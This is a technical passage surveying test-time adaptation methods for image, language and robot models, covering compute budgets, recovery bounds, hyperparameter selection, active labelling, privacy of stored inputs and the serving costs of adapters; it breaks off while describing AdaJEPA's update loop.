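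These results come from an easy kind of stream, in which images arrived in random order, with one corruption at a time, and the model was reset before the next corruption. LAME, which suits long runs of one class, did worse than the frozen model in all 240 comparisons. The researchers used each method's default settings and a single random seed. They used recorded processing times to calculate which batches a model would miss, without running a live stream. They left out MEMO and DDA as too slow to compete.

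The pattern was the same on a ViT-Base, whose frozen accuracy is 55.5%. The most accurate method without a time limit was SPA, which trains the model to give the same prediction for an image and for altered copies of it. It reached 70.1% but took 588 ms per batch, compared with 98.5 ms for the frozen model. When batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could handle them, SPA's accuracy fell to 12.2%, while NEO reached 59.2%. No method fell to random guessing on average when a small budget ran out, because a ViT has no stored batch statistics to lose. ETA still reached 57.9% with 2.5 seconds of overhead per corruption.

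ImageNet-v2 contains newer photographs that resemble the original ImageNet ones. The frozen ResNet-50 scored 63.2% on it, and no adaptation method improved on that noticeably, even with unlimited time.

Slower hardware widens the gap between methods that need little computation and methods that need a lot. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Sreeram and colleagues ran a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10-C. The frozen model needed about half a second per batch, and Tent added 1.33 seconds, 2.7 times the frozen model's time. On the desktop graphics card, Tent's extra work took about as long as the prediction.

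Without a time limit, accuracy was 61.3% for the frozen model, 77.2% with recomputed statistics and 79.7% with Tent. When batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them, Tent's accuracy fell to 24.0% on the Raspberry Pi and 41.3% on the graphics card. On the Raspberry Pi, Tent overtook recomputed statistics only when batches arrived at a quarter of that speed. On such a device, recomputing the statistics provides most of the gain and adds almost no time.

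### Adapting less often

A system can save time by adapting to only some of its inputs. On long streams this may even improve accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues joined the 15 corruptions end to end without resets, in 11 different orders:

| Method | Error if it adapts to every batch | Error if it skips batches for lack of time |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| SHOT | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| SAR | 59.8% | 60.4% |
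| EATA | 56.4% | 57.7% |

Skipping updates helped Tent and SHOT because it gave their errors fewer chances to accumulate. EATA and SAR had less to gain because they already filter the samples they adapt on. But Tent's 65.6% error rate is barely better than the 66.7% achieved by recomputing statistics without any gradient steps, so skipping limited the damage from Tent's updates without making them worth the extra compute.

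A model can also adapt for a while and then stop. In the budget test above, eight seconds was enough for ETA to update the model on about 138 of the 781 batches. Accuracy over the whole corruption was 46.9%, compared with 48.4% when ETA adapted throughout. Less than a fifth of the updates provided about 95% of the improvement over the frozen model.

This suggests adapting only when a detector finds that the inputs have changed. Suppose a batch arrives every 100 ms and conditions change once an hour. Running ETA continuously would add about 35 minutes of computation per hour. If checking a batch for a shift takes as long as recomputing its statistics, the detector would add 43 seconds per hour, and each adaptation would add another eight seconds.

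The calculation and the budget test both assume a perfect detector, since the model in the budget test started adapting at the first batch of each corruption. A real detector could compare the statistics of recent batches with the stored ones, but the recent statistics also change when the mix of classes changes, as in the hospital with sicker patients. The detector might then start a harmful adaptation. It could also miss a shift, leaving the system as inaccurate as the frozen model.

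Some applications need answers as inputs arrive, while others can collect all their inputs first. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) makes this distinction for recordings of brain activity. Continuous bedside monitoring requires a method that works during the stream, such as Tent or T3A. For a sleep study, SHOT can process the complete recordings first. However, more time did not make gradient methods reliable. Of these three methods, only T3A, which uses no gradients, had a positive average gain in all three of the paper's groups of tests.

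### Sending the work to another device

A device that is too weak to adapt can let a stronger one do it. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, designed such a system for smart glasses, which have little memory and whose camera images may be too private to send. It works as follows:

1. The glasses summarise an image by how much fine and coarse detail it contains. The version used in the timing test takes 708 bytes, compared with 150,528 for an uncompressed image of 224 × 224 pixels.
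2. They send this summary to a phone or laptop, where a small classifier estimates which mixture of brightness change, blur, noise and other damage would produce it.
3. The phone or laptop applies the same damage to labelled images that it already holds.
4. It trains a copy of the model on these images with the correct labels, changing only the normalisation layers and the first block.
5. It sends the changed weights back to the glasses.

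Step 4 replaces the label-free loss with a supervised one, so the model cannot lower its loss by becoming confidently wrong. This requires storing labelled source data, which means the system is not test-time adaptation in the strict sense.

Corti and colleagues timed the process on a circuit board with the same class of processor as a commercial pair of smart glasses. The model was a small network that detects whether a person is in view. With a laptop as the helper, one adaptation took about 85 seconds: 41 to damage the stored images and 44 to train. The computation on the board took 38 ms, and they estimated that sending the data over Bluetooth would take 140 ms. With a Samsung Galaxy S23 phone instead of the laptop, creating the damaged images and training took about 302 seconds.

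The glasses can keep predicting with the old weights during the update, so latency hardly changes. How much the delay matters depends on how long the new conditions last. If they last an hour, waiting for the laptop takes up 2.4% of that time and waiting for the phone takes up 8.4%. If the wearer leaves a dim room after five minutes, the phone's update arrives too late to help.

The gain is considerable when conditions last. Across 63 mixtures of image damage, average accuracy on the person-detection task rose from 65.3% to 72.8%. Training on images with exactly matching damage would have reached 74.4%. Minimising entropy on the same images lowered accuracy to 62.7%.

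These mixtures all came from the ten kinds of damage the classifier was trained to recognise. The system treats anything else, such as fog or motion blur, as the closest mixture of those ten, and Corti and colleagues expect that this could sometimes leave the model less accurate than before. They did not measure how much energy the laptop or phone used. With a phone as the helper, each update occupies four processor cores for about five minutes, so the system may save the glasses' battery by using more of the phone's.

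## Data: how many inputs, of what kind, and what must be stored

The smart-glasses system relies on labelled training images stored on a phone or laptop. Test-time adaptation in the strict sense does not need them, but still needs enough unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. Many methods also use information that the developer computed from the training data before release. Researchers often choose settings such as the learning rate using test labels that a deployed system would not have.

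### How long recovery takes after a shift

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou and colleagues analyse how many batches a model needs to recover from a sudden shift. Their measure, recovery complexity, is the time after which the excess error stays below a target ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ at each step:

τ(ε, δ) = the smallest t for which P(Eᵤ > ε) ≤ δ at every u ≥ t

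The excess error Eᵤ is the model's true loss at batch u minus the true loss of a reference model. The reference model has the lowest proxy loss among models close to the original weights, so it is the best that adaptation could be expected to reach, though it can still make errors.

Recovery depends on how well the gradients of the proxy loss Lₚ and the true loss L agree. The paper assumes that

∇L · ∇Lₚ ≥ α‖∇L‖² − ζ

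where α is the strength of the agreement and ζ allows for errors in the proxy. Any method that learns only from noisy proxy gradients then needs at least

τ ≥ constant × (C/B) × 1 / [α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²]

batches in the worst case. B is the batch size, and C is a factor of at least 1 that grows with the dependence between neighbouring inputs. With a perfect proxy (ζ = 0), the bound is proportional to C/(Bα²ε). Halving the target error doubles the time, and halving the agreement quadruples it. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches but leaves the total number of inputs unchanged.

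This bound does not depend on the size of the shift, but it applies only to shifts large enough to need correcting. Recentring has a similar threshold, which falls as the batch grows. Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a simple method that takes one gradient step per batch. That bound grows only logarithmically with the shift, so raising the shift from 10 to 100 times ε roughly doubles the bound on recovery time.

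More inputs cannot remove the error that comes from using a proxy loss. At the proxy loss's minimum, its gradient is zero, so the assumption above guarantees only that the squared size of the true gradient is at most ζ/α. Under the paper's assumptions about the shape of the loss, the true loss there can still be up to ζ/(2αμ) above its minimum, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The upper bound also applies only when ε is at least 2ζ/(αμδ). If ζ/(αμ) is 0.01 and δ is 10%, the smallest excess loss it covers is 0.2, however long the stream. The lower bound alone does not show this floor, because it shrinks as ζ grows.

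The factor C tells how much dependence between inputs reduces the value of a batch:

C = 1 + 4√ρ / (1 − √ρ)

Here ρ is defined so that knowing all earlier inputs changes the probability of any event i steps later by at most ρⁱ. With ρ = 0.25, C is 1 + 2/0.5 = 5, so a batch of 64 inputs is equivalent to 64/5 = 12.8 independent ones. With ρ = 0.81, C is 37 and the same batch is equivalent to fewer than two. These figures are conservative because the formula comes from an upper limit on the noise in the gradient.

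Frequent shifts leave less time to benefit from recovery. Apart from a correction for gradual change, the share of batches on which the model misses its target is at most

δ + (K + 1)τ/T

for a stream of T batches with K shifts. If recovery takes 50 batches and δ is 5%, four shifts in 1,000 batches give a limit of 30%. With 19 shifts the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Zhou and colleagues measured positive agreement between the gradients on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each dataset. When neighbouring inputs were strongly related, the agreement became negative and Tent collapsed. Every additional batch of such inputs can push the model in the wrong direction. Measuring α requires labels, so an operator cannot use the formula to calculate how many inputs a new deployment will need.

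### How many inputs are enough in practice

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) varied the number of inputs used for adaptation. They adapted a model to a small set of images, froze it, and tested it on all 10,000 images with the same corruption. A phone might work this way if it could adapt only from time to time.

On CIFAR-10-C images with heavy Gaussian noise, a frozen ResNet-26 was 26.9% accurate. SHOT raised this to 37.1% with 128 images, about 47% with 256, and about 74% with 8,192. Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer, and Tent reached only about 46% with 8,192. In fog, where the frozen model was already 60.6% accurate, SHOT raised accuracy to about 84% with 8,192 images.

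More data did not always help. With a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when the number of noisy images rose from 4,096 to 8,192. Tent reached 78.5% with the larger set.

Freezing the model before the test lowers these scores. Tent normally recomputes the normalisation statistics for each batch it classifies, but here it had to use stored ones. The 512 images make only eight batches of 64, so inaccurate stored statistics may explain part of Tent's failure, as in the tests with limited time budgets.

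Testing on the images used for adaptation has the opposite effect. After adapting on 128 images, SHOT scored 45.3% on those images and 37.1% on the full set.

Performance also depends on how many inputs arrive together. When Dong and colleagues ran EATA on gradually changing ImageNet-C images, its accuracy was 46.7% with batches of 64 and 0.05% with single images, compared with 34.5% for the frozen model. In their tests on birdsong recordings, Tent raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed birds and false alarms, from 71.1 to 73.2 with batches of 64, but lowered it to 47.1 with single recordings. LeanTTA, their own method for single inputs, reached 72.5.

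### Missing classes and mixed conditions

A phone's owner may photograph only a few of the classes a model knows. Danilowski and colleagues therefore adapted the ResNet-26 to noisy images from some of the ten CIFAR-10-C classes, using 960 images per class. With two classes, SHOT raised accuracy across all ten classes from 26.9% to 57.4%. With nine, accuracy exceeded 70%, although part of the additional gain came from having more images.

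In the two-class test, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 on the eight missing classes but only 1.3 on the two that SHOT had seen. Noise affects every class in a similar way, so a correction learned from cars can help with cats. The smaller gain on the familiar classes may be due to SHOT's variety term, which spreads predictions over all ten classes even when the images belong to only two. The choice of classes also affected the scores, because the frozen model mistook a disproportionate number of noisy images for frogs and so scored higher whenever the test included real frogs.

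None of the five methods clearly improved on the frozen model when the adaptation set combined images with different corruptions. SHOT did worse than the frozen model on the full mixture, probably because it grouped images by corruption as well as by class and gave them wrong pseudo-labels. SHOT did benefit from a mixture of styles on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but that test used the same images for adaptation and scoring. In the *MoETTA* experiments, Tent improved accuracy on a mixture of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, but the model was a vision transformer and kept adapting during the test.

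An image can also have several corruptions at once, such as fog and motion blur. SHOT's accuracy was 79.9% with one corruption per image and 39.1% with three. A frozen model would also be less accurate on such images, so the drop alone does not show that SHOT stopped helping, although Danilowski and colleagues count it as a failure of adaptation.

### What methods keep from the training data

A method can avoid storing training images on the device and still depend on them. The amounts for EATA and RMT come from the settings used by Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*:

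| Method | What it takes from training | Source data for computing it |
|---|---|---|
| NEO | Nothing beyond the model | None |
| LeanTTA | Mean and variance of each normalisation channel | None, as the model already contains them |
| FOA | Feature statistics | As few as 32 images |
| EATA | Importance of each adapted weight | 2,000 images |
| RMT | Average features of each class | 10% of the training set |
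| EcoTTA | Small added networks | The training set, in three passes for ImageNet |

RMT uses the class averages to keep the adapted features close to the original ones. Ten percent of the ImageNet training set is about 128,000 images. RMT also replays source images during adaptation, so Cygert and colleagues tested a version without replay, RMT-SF.

These stored quantities are often small, but they can determine whether a method keeps working. On the long streams in *RDumb*, EATA's anchoring, which relies on the importance estimates, prevented the collapse that ETA suffered. Someone who downloads a model without source data could use NEO or ETA but would have to find suitable images before using EATA.

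### The labels behind the settings

The learning rate and other hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust) can determine whether adaptation helps or causes collapse. Developers normally choose them with a labelled validation set, which a system adapting to unknown conditions does not have. Cygert and colleagues found that most papers on adaptation list their final settings without explaining how those were chosen. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods using settings selected with test labels, so its results show the best case for each method.

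Cygert and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains without those labels. For each method they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, plus eight more configurations for SAR and EATA, and chose one configuration by each of several criteria. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, with batches of ten. The frozen ResNet-50 scored 18.0%.

| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Accuracy on source data | Accuracy on another benchmark | Lowest entropy |
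|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 31.4% | 30.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| EATA | 36.0% | 32.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% |
| SAR | 31.3% | 30.9% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| RMT-SF | 31.5% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% |

Choosing settings with 100 labels preserved, on average, 89% of the gain over the frozen model. Choosing them by accuracy on source data preserved 77%, but this requires labelled source images after adaptation. Settings chosen on another benchmark preserved 62%, and with them EATA, the best method when all the labels were available, did worse than the frozen model. Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy works worst for methods that minimise entropy, because a collapsed model also has low entropy.

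Other label-free criteria worked for some methods and failed for others. Choosing settings by how well predictions agreed across altered copies of an image worked reasonably well for Tent and SAR but left AdaContrast at 3.9%. MEMO was the least sensitive to the choice because it returns to its original weights after every image.

Choosing settings with all the test labels did not guarantee a gain either. On DomainNet-126, the frozen model scored 54.7%. With settings chosen this way, Tent, EATA, SAR, MEMO and RMT-SF scored between 52.2% and 54.4%, and only AdaContrast beat the frozen model, at 56.5%.

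Settings that suit a short test may also fail later. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent's accuracy was 60.4% with the best settings and 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 53.6% for the frozen model.

One partial solution is to tune on conditions that are not part of the test. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposed choosing all settings on corruptions held out from ImageNet-C and then testing on other datasets. Lim and colleagues tuned their reset method on 5% of one long stream and used the same settings across their benchmarks. This avoids using test labels to choose the settings, but it depends on the new conditions being similar enough to the old ones.

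Choosing settings during use also takes extra compute. Jhawar and Wang point out that Cygert and colleagues' criteria apply only after each candidate has run. Comparing eight settings therefore takes eight adaptation runs, in addition to any labels.

### Buying a few labels

If 100 labels are enough to choose good settings, an operator might also use labels to train the model. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced this approach and a method for it, SimATTA. The system selects informative inputs from each batch, and a person or another source labels them within a fixed budget. In HILTTA, from *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), the labels also help choose the hyperparameters. EATTA, from *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), needs one label per batch.

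*WISE-ATTA* uses fewer labels and spreads them over time. It requests a label when a batch has unusually many confident predictions compared with recent batches, assuming the model is then stable enough to learn from a correction. From that batch, it selects the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. The label trains the final classifier, while entropy minimisation continues to adjust the normalisation layers.

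The paper reports these errors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error with resets between corruptions | Error without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 52.0% | 56.9% |
| SimATTA | 3 | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| EATTA | 1 | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 51.6% | 53.3% |

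With resets, ETA, which uses no labels, had a lower error than every active method except WISE-ATTA at its full budget. Labels were more useful when the model kept its updates throughout the stream: WISE-ATTA's error was then 3.6 points below ETA's. To achieve this, WISE-ATTA used one label per batch, or about 11,700 for the 15 corruptions.

The first labels had the greatest effect. On ImageNet-R, labelling a fifth of the batches, which took about 94 labels, lowered the ResNet-50's error from 58.0% to 53.9%. But ETA reached 54.0% without labels, so most of this gain only made up for starting with a weaker label-free method. The advantage over ETA was larger with a vision transformer, where WISE-ATTA's error was 42.6% with one label per batch, compared with 48.8% for ETA.

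Labels also have to arrive quickly. On ImageNet-K, a collection of sketches, the transformer's error was 66.8% without labels, 58.0% when each label arrived immediately, and 67.9% when each arrived 50 batches late. With a delay of 200 batches, the error reached 93.0%, probably because the model had changed too much for the old corrections to help. A camera that takes 30 images per second fills 50 batches in less than two minutes, which leaves an annotator little time. The ResNet-50's error rose only from 64.6% to 66.2% at the longest delay.

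### Keeping users' inputs

Privacy is one reason to adapt on the device instead of sending images to a server. But a device that adapts only occasionally has to save inputs until the next update, and many methods keep a buffer even when they adapt continuously. Each entry in the buffers tested by Alhuwaider and colleagues contains the input, its pseudo-label, the prediction's uncertainty and class probabilities, and the entry's age. They tested buffers with as few as 32 images, while SimATTA keeps 300 in the *WISE-ATTA* comparison. The storage space these buffers need is a minor concern compared with the risk of keeping private photographs.

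The rules that make a buffer useful can also increase the privacy risk of storing images. A buffer balanced by class may keep an image from a rare class long after it has replaced many from common classes. A rule that rejects near-duplicates favours unusual images, which may be easier to connect to a particular person or place. Deleting old images on a fixed schedule would limit this risk, but could remove the only example of a rare class.

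Other methods keep much less. LeanTTA discards its correction after every input. NEO stores only a running mean of features. After the first image, this mean is that image's feature vector, but after thousands of images it reveals little about any one of them. T3A keeps feature vectors instead of images. A method that stores images and updates layers throughout the network cannot replace them with feature vectors, because it has to pass the images through those layers again.

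Active adaptation exposes inputs more directly, since someone has to look at an image to label it. WISE-ATTA selects images by how much their predictions are changing, without checking whether they show a face or a medical record. A larger model on the same device could label the images privately, but a small device may not have the memory and compute to run it.

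## Adapting through context or weights: language models and robots

A language model can use earlier text directly, whereas a buffer of stored images affects later predictions only after the model has trained on it. For example, if a user pastes in a hospital's list of abbreviations, a language model can interpret the next medical note correctly without changing its weights.

A system's output is a function f(x; c, θ), where x is the new input, c is the context or other short-term state, and θ is the weights. Weight adaptation changes θ, whereas context adaptation changes only c, so deleting c restores the original behaviour. Reasoning for longer before answering differs from both because it uses more computation per answer and, as Niu and colleagues note in their survey, typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

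Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With full attention, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. To process a new token, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Both the cache and the work per new token grow in proportion to the length of the context.

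### Fast weights, a borderline case

Some models change a few of their weights while they read. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do this with a matrix W that already exists in each of the chosen layers. They divide the text into chunks of, for example, 512 or 1,024 tokens. The model processes a chunk with the current W and then updates it for the next chunk:

W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ

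Here zₜ is the vector that enters the matrix at token t, and vₜ is a target computed from the tokens around it, including the next one. This is one gradient step on a loss that rewards W for turning zₜ into vₜ. When a later token produces the vector zₙ, the update adds the following to the layer's output:

η Σ vₜ(zₜ · zₙ)

If a document mentions "Dr Osei" early on, the next "Dr" produces a similar vector, and the sum pushes the prediction towards "Osei".

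A model with fixed weights could compute the same sum by storing every vₜ and zₜ and weighting the values by similarity, which is a simple form of attention. So the same calculation can be described as either weight adaptation or context adaptation. In practice, the two differ in memory use, because W has a fixed size while the list of stored vectors grows with the text. The updates to W work like short-term state if the system discards them after each document, but they raise the same problems of forgetting and accumulated error as Tent's updates if it keeps them for unrelated inputs.

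### Long documents

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) replaces full attention with a window of about the last 8,000 tokens. To retain older text, its model, TTT-E2E, takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens to reduce its error in predicting the next token. The step updates one part of each layer in the last quarter of the network, while a second part stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in training.

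The developer has to prepare the model for these updates by training it to minimise the loss that remains after them. This requires computing gradients of gradients. In a small experiment, a model trained in the ordinary way gained little from the same updates.

With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest contexts 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage in prediction came mostly from early tokens and was already present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do better because they only have to suit the next stretch of text.

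The updates did not preserve exact details. In one test the model had to find a passkey hidden in a long text:

| Length of text | Full attention | 8,000-token window only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32,000 tokens | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99% | 7% | 6% |

An 8,000-token window covers a quarter of the middle-length text and a sixteenth of the longest. TTT-E2E's scores are close to these shares, so it apparently found the passkey only when the passkey was still inside the window. Training TTT-E2E was also 3.4 times slower than training with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training.

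The method of Feng and colleagues can be added to an existing model with further training that takes relatively little compute. It improved Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. This is the largest in scale of the 2026 results, but the method keeps ordinary attention, so the cache still grows. *Select-TTT* (2026) reports that the benefit largely disappears on realistic questions about long web pages. It attributes this to the method writing every chunk into the weights with equal strength, so that irrelevant text dilutes the useful part. *Select-TTT* instead writes chunks more strongly if they are relevant to the user's question, which improved results on two benchmarks with two models. The resulting weights suit that question, so another question about the same document may need different ones.

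Other work changes what the model stores or how much it can store. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) computes the update directly from stored activations before the model starts its answer. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) compares models of at most 760 million weights, at 32,000 tokens, with the total size of the fast weights held equal. These experiments measure how well a model remembers a long text, not how well it recovers from a shift between training and use.

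### TLM: learning a field from its questions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, address such shifts directly. Their method, TLM, adapts a model to a field such as medicine using only unlabelled questions. The proxy loss is the perplexity of the question:

P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

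TLM ignores questions with a perplexity below about 20 and weights the others in proportion to their perplexity. EATA instead favors inputs with confident predictions, because uncertain ones may be wrong. TLM trains on predicting the next token of the question, which is always known, so difficult text can teach the model more.

Predicting questions well is only a proxy for answering them. As in test-time training for images, an update helps only if the gradients of the two losses, here for predicting the question and for answering it, point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues found that they did in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions with known answers.

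TLM leaves the original weights in place and trains a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are narrow matrices that share a small inner dimension, the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 for it has 65,536. After adaptation, models with LoRA kept more of their ability at school mathematics than models in which every weight had changed. That test did not cover whether they kept their safety training.

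The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The score measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. "Offline" means adapting on the whole set of questions before answering, and "online" means updating after every 100 questions:

| Field | Frozen model | Tent, offline | TLM, offline | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
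| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Entropy minimisation severely damaged the model, whereas TLM improved it in every field. But the online gains in medicine and finance were only about 5%, so most of the improvement there depended on having the questions in advance. The abstract reports gains of at least 20% in specialist fields, but the older Llama 2 13B gained 16% in finance. Word overlap can also rise because answers become more like the references in style. On school mathematics problems, where only the exact answer counts, TLM raised Llama 3 8B from 76.1% to 80.7% and Qwen2.5-7B from 83.8% to 84.2%.

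Offline, TLM needed 4,772 backward passes for 5,000 questions, so skipping the easy ones saved little computation. Online, it needed only 1,514, because more questions fell below the threshold as the model improved. TLM also worked on a version of Llama 3 8B with 4-bit weights, raising its score in medicine from 0.124 to 0.231. The main experiments compared TLM only with other ways of changing weights, so they do not show whether adding a medical text to the context would have worked as well.

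### The same examples in context and in weights

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, compared context and weights directly. A user supplies a few solved examples of a task and then asks a new question. In ordinary use the examples only go into the context. Akyürek and colleagues also trained on them:

1. Remove one example and put the others in the context.
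2. Train a LoRA adapter to produce the missing answer, and the answers in the context as well.
3. Repeat this with other examples removed and in many different orders.
4. Answer the new question with the adapter in place and all the examples in the context.

Because the examples have labels, the loss measures real errors. This makes the task easier than test-time adaptation with unlabelled inputs.

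On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language tasks, the same 8-billion-weight model reached these averages with ten examples per task:

| How the model used the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 40.9% |
| In context only | 50.5% |
| Trained on each example separately | 51.5% |
| Trained with the other examples in context | 57.8% |

Training therefore raised accuracy 7.3 points above context alone, but only when the training tasks used the examples as context. Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on 12 tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two others. It dropped from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, perhaps because that task requires step-by-step calculation rather than recognising a pattern.

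The improvement was larger on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, where accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of the gain came from rotating and flipping each puzzle and choosing the final answer by majority vote. The developers had also fine-tuned the model on similar puzzles beforehand. The result shows how much updates can help a small model, but not what the best systems could do, since the same comparison lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3. The whole procedure took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

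### When, how far and in which directions to adapt

Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, analyses this setting, in which the context contains labelled examples. The analysis starts from the errors the model makes on each example when it sees only the others. For small updates, these errors split into independent patterns, which training corrects at different speeds. After T gradient steps, the corrected share of a pattern is

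1 − (1 − ρλ)ᵀ

where ρ is the step size and λ measures how strongly the adaptable weights influence that pattern. Some of each error is noise that the model should not learn. If κ is the ratio of noise to learnable signal, the ideal share under the paper's Gaussian assumptions is λ/(λ + κ). With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Gradient steps | Strong pattern (λ = 1) | Weak pattern (λ = 0.1) |
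|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% |
| Ideal share | 80% | 29% |

For a single pattern, updating beats context alone if it corrects less than twice the ideal share. Fifty steps therefore do harm for the weak pattern, while five are close to ideal. If the examples are four times as noisy, the ideal share for the weak pattern falls to 9%, and even five steps do harm. The best number of steps depends on the examples, so a fixed number can fail after a shift. Wakayama proposes choosing the number by how well the assumptions it implies explain the examples, and proves a guarantee against overfitting for this method.

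The direction of the update matters because updating one part of the network may fit the examples perfectly but leave the answer to the new question unchanged. The paper derives a score for choosing which attention layers, or which parts of them, to update. The theory covers only small changes made in a few steps, and it needs labelled examples, so it fits the method of Akyürek and colleagues better than TLM.

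### What context and adapters cost to serve

The costs of context recur with every call. The model has to process the examples or documents again each time, unless the server keeps their cache. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, this comes to 131 KB per token. An adapter has a fixed size. The ones that Akyürek and colleagues trained for ARC had rank 128 and covered most of the large matrices in the network. The sizes below follow from these dimensions:

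| What the server keeps for one user | Size |
|---|---|
| Cache for 2,000 tokens of context | 0.26 GB |
| Cache for 20,000 tokens of context | 2.6 GB |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 0.04 GB |
| Adapter of rank 128 | 0.6 GB |
| Separate copy of the whole model | 16 GB |

The large adapter takes as much memory as about 4,500 tokens of context. A short list of preferences therefore takes less memory as context, while a long manual that a user always needs may take less as an adapter, if the adapter can learn enough from it. The method of Akyürek and colleagues saves no tokens, because the examples stay in the context after training.

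Adapters also complicate serving many users at once. A server is efficient because it multiplies the inputs of many users by the same matrix W in one operation. With a separate adapter for each user u, it has to compute

y = Wx + Bᵤ(Aᵤx)

The server can still share the first product, but the second uses different matrices for each user, which the server must keep in fast memory or load when a request arrives. Adding BᵤAᵤ to W in advance removes the extra work, but the resulting matrix serves only one user. Specialised software such as vLLM, which Akyürek and colleagues used, can run requests with different adapters together. Fast weights pose the same problem for every conversation. In a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, 88 million change as the model reads.

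For a million users, rank-8 adapters would take about 40 TB and rank-128 adapters about 600 TB. Text takes far less space to store between calls, and it remains usable when the developer releases a new model. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so a new release requires retraining every adapter.

### Robots that infer conditions from recent motion

A robot usually runs its own copy of a model, so sharing a server matters less than reacting in time. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik introduced for a four-legged robot in 2021, uses short-term state instead of weight updates. The developer trains two networks in simulation:

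1. The simulator varies conditions such as friction, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. An encoder compresses the true conditions into a short vector.
2. A control network learns to walk, using this vector together with the robot's current posture and movement.
3. A second network learns to estimate the vector from the robot's recent movements and commands. The simulator provides the correct vector, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

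On the real robot, nobody knows the true conditions, but the second network can estimate them from roughly the last half second of motion. If the legs push as usual and the body rises less than expected, the estimate shifts towards a heavier load, and the control network makes the legs push harder. All weights stay fixed, so the method needs no backward pass and bad updates cannot make it collapse. However, it can only be expected to work in conditions similar to those the developer varied in simulation.

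### AdaJEPA: a world model that corrects itself

Weight updates can help when the developer did not foresee the new conditions. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, a project led from New York University, adapt a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. The model turns each camera image into a vector z, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and a planned action. The system then repeats this loop:

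1. Search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the vector of a goal image.
2. Carry out only the first few actions.
3. Compare the predicted vector with the one computed from the new camera image.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce the error on the five most recent transitions, changing only the last layers of the image encoder and the predictor.
5. Plan again with the updated model.

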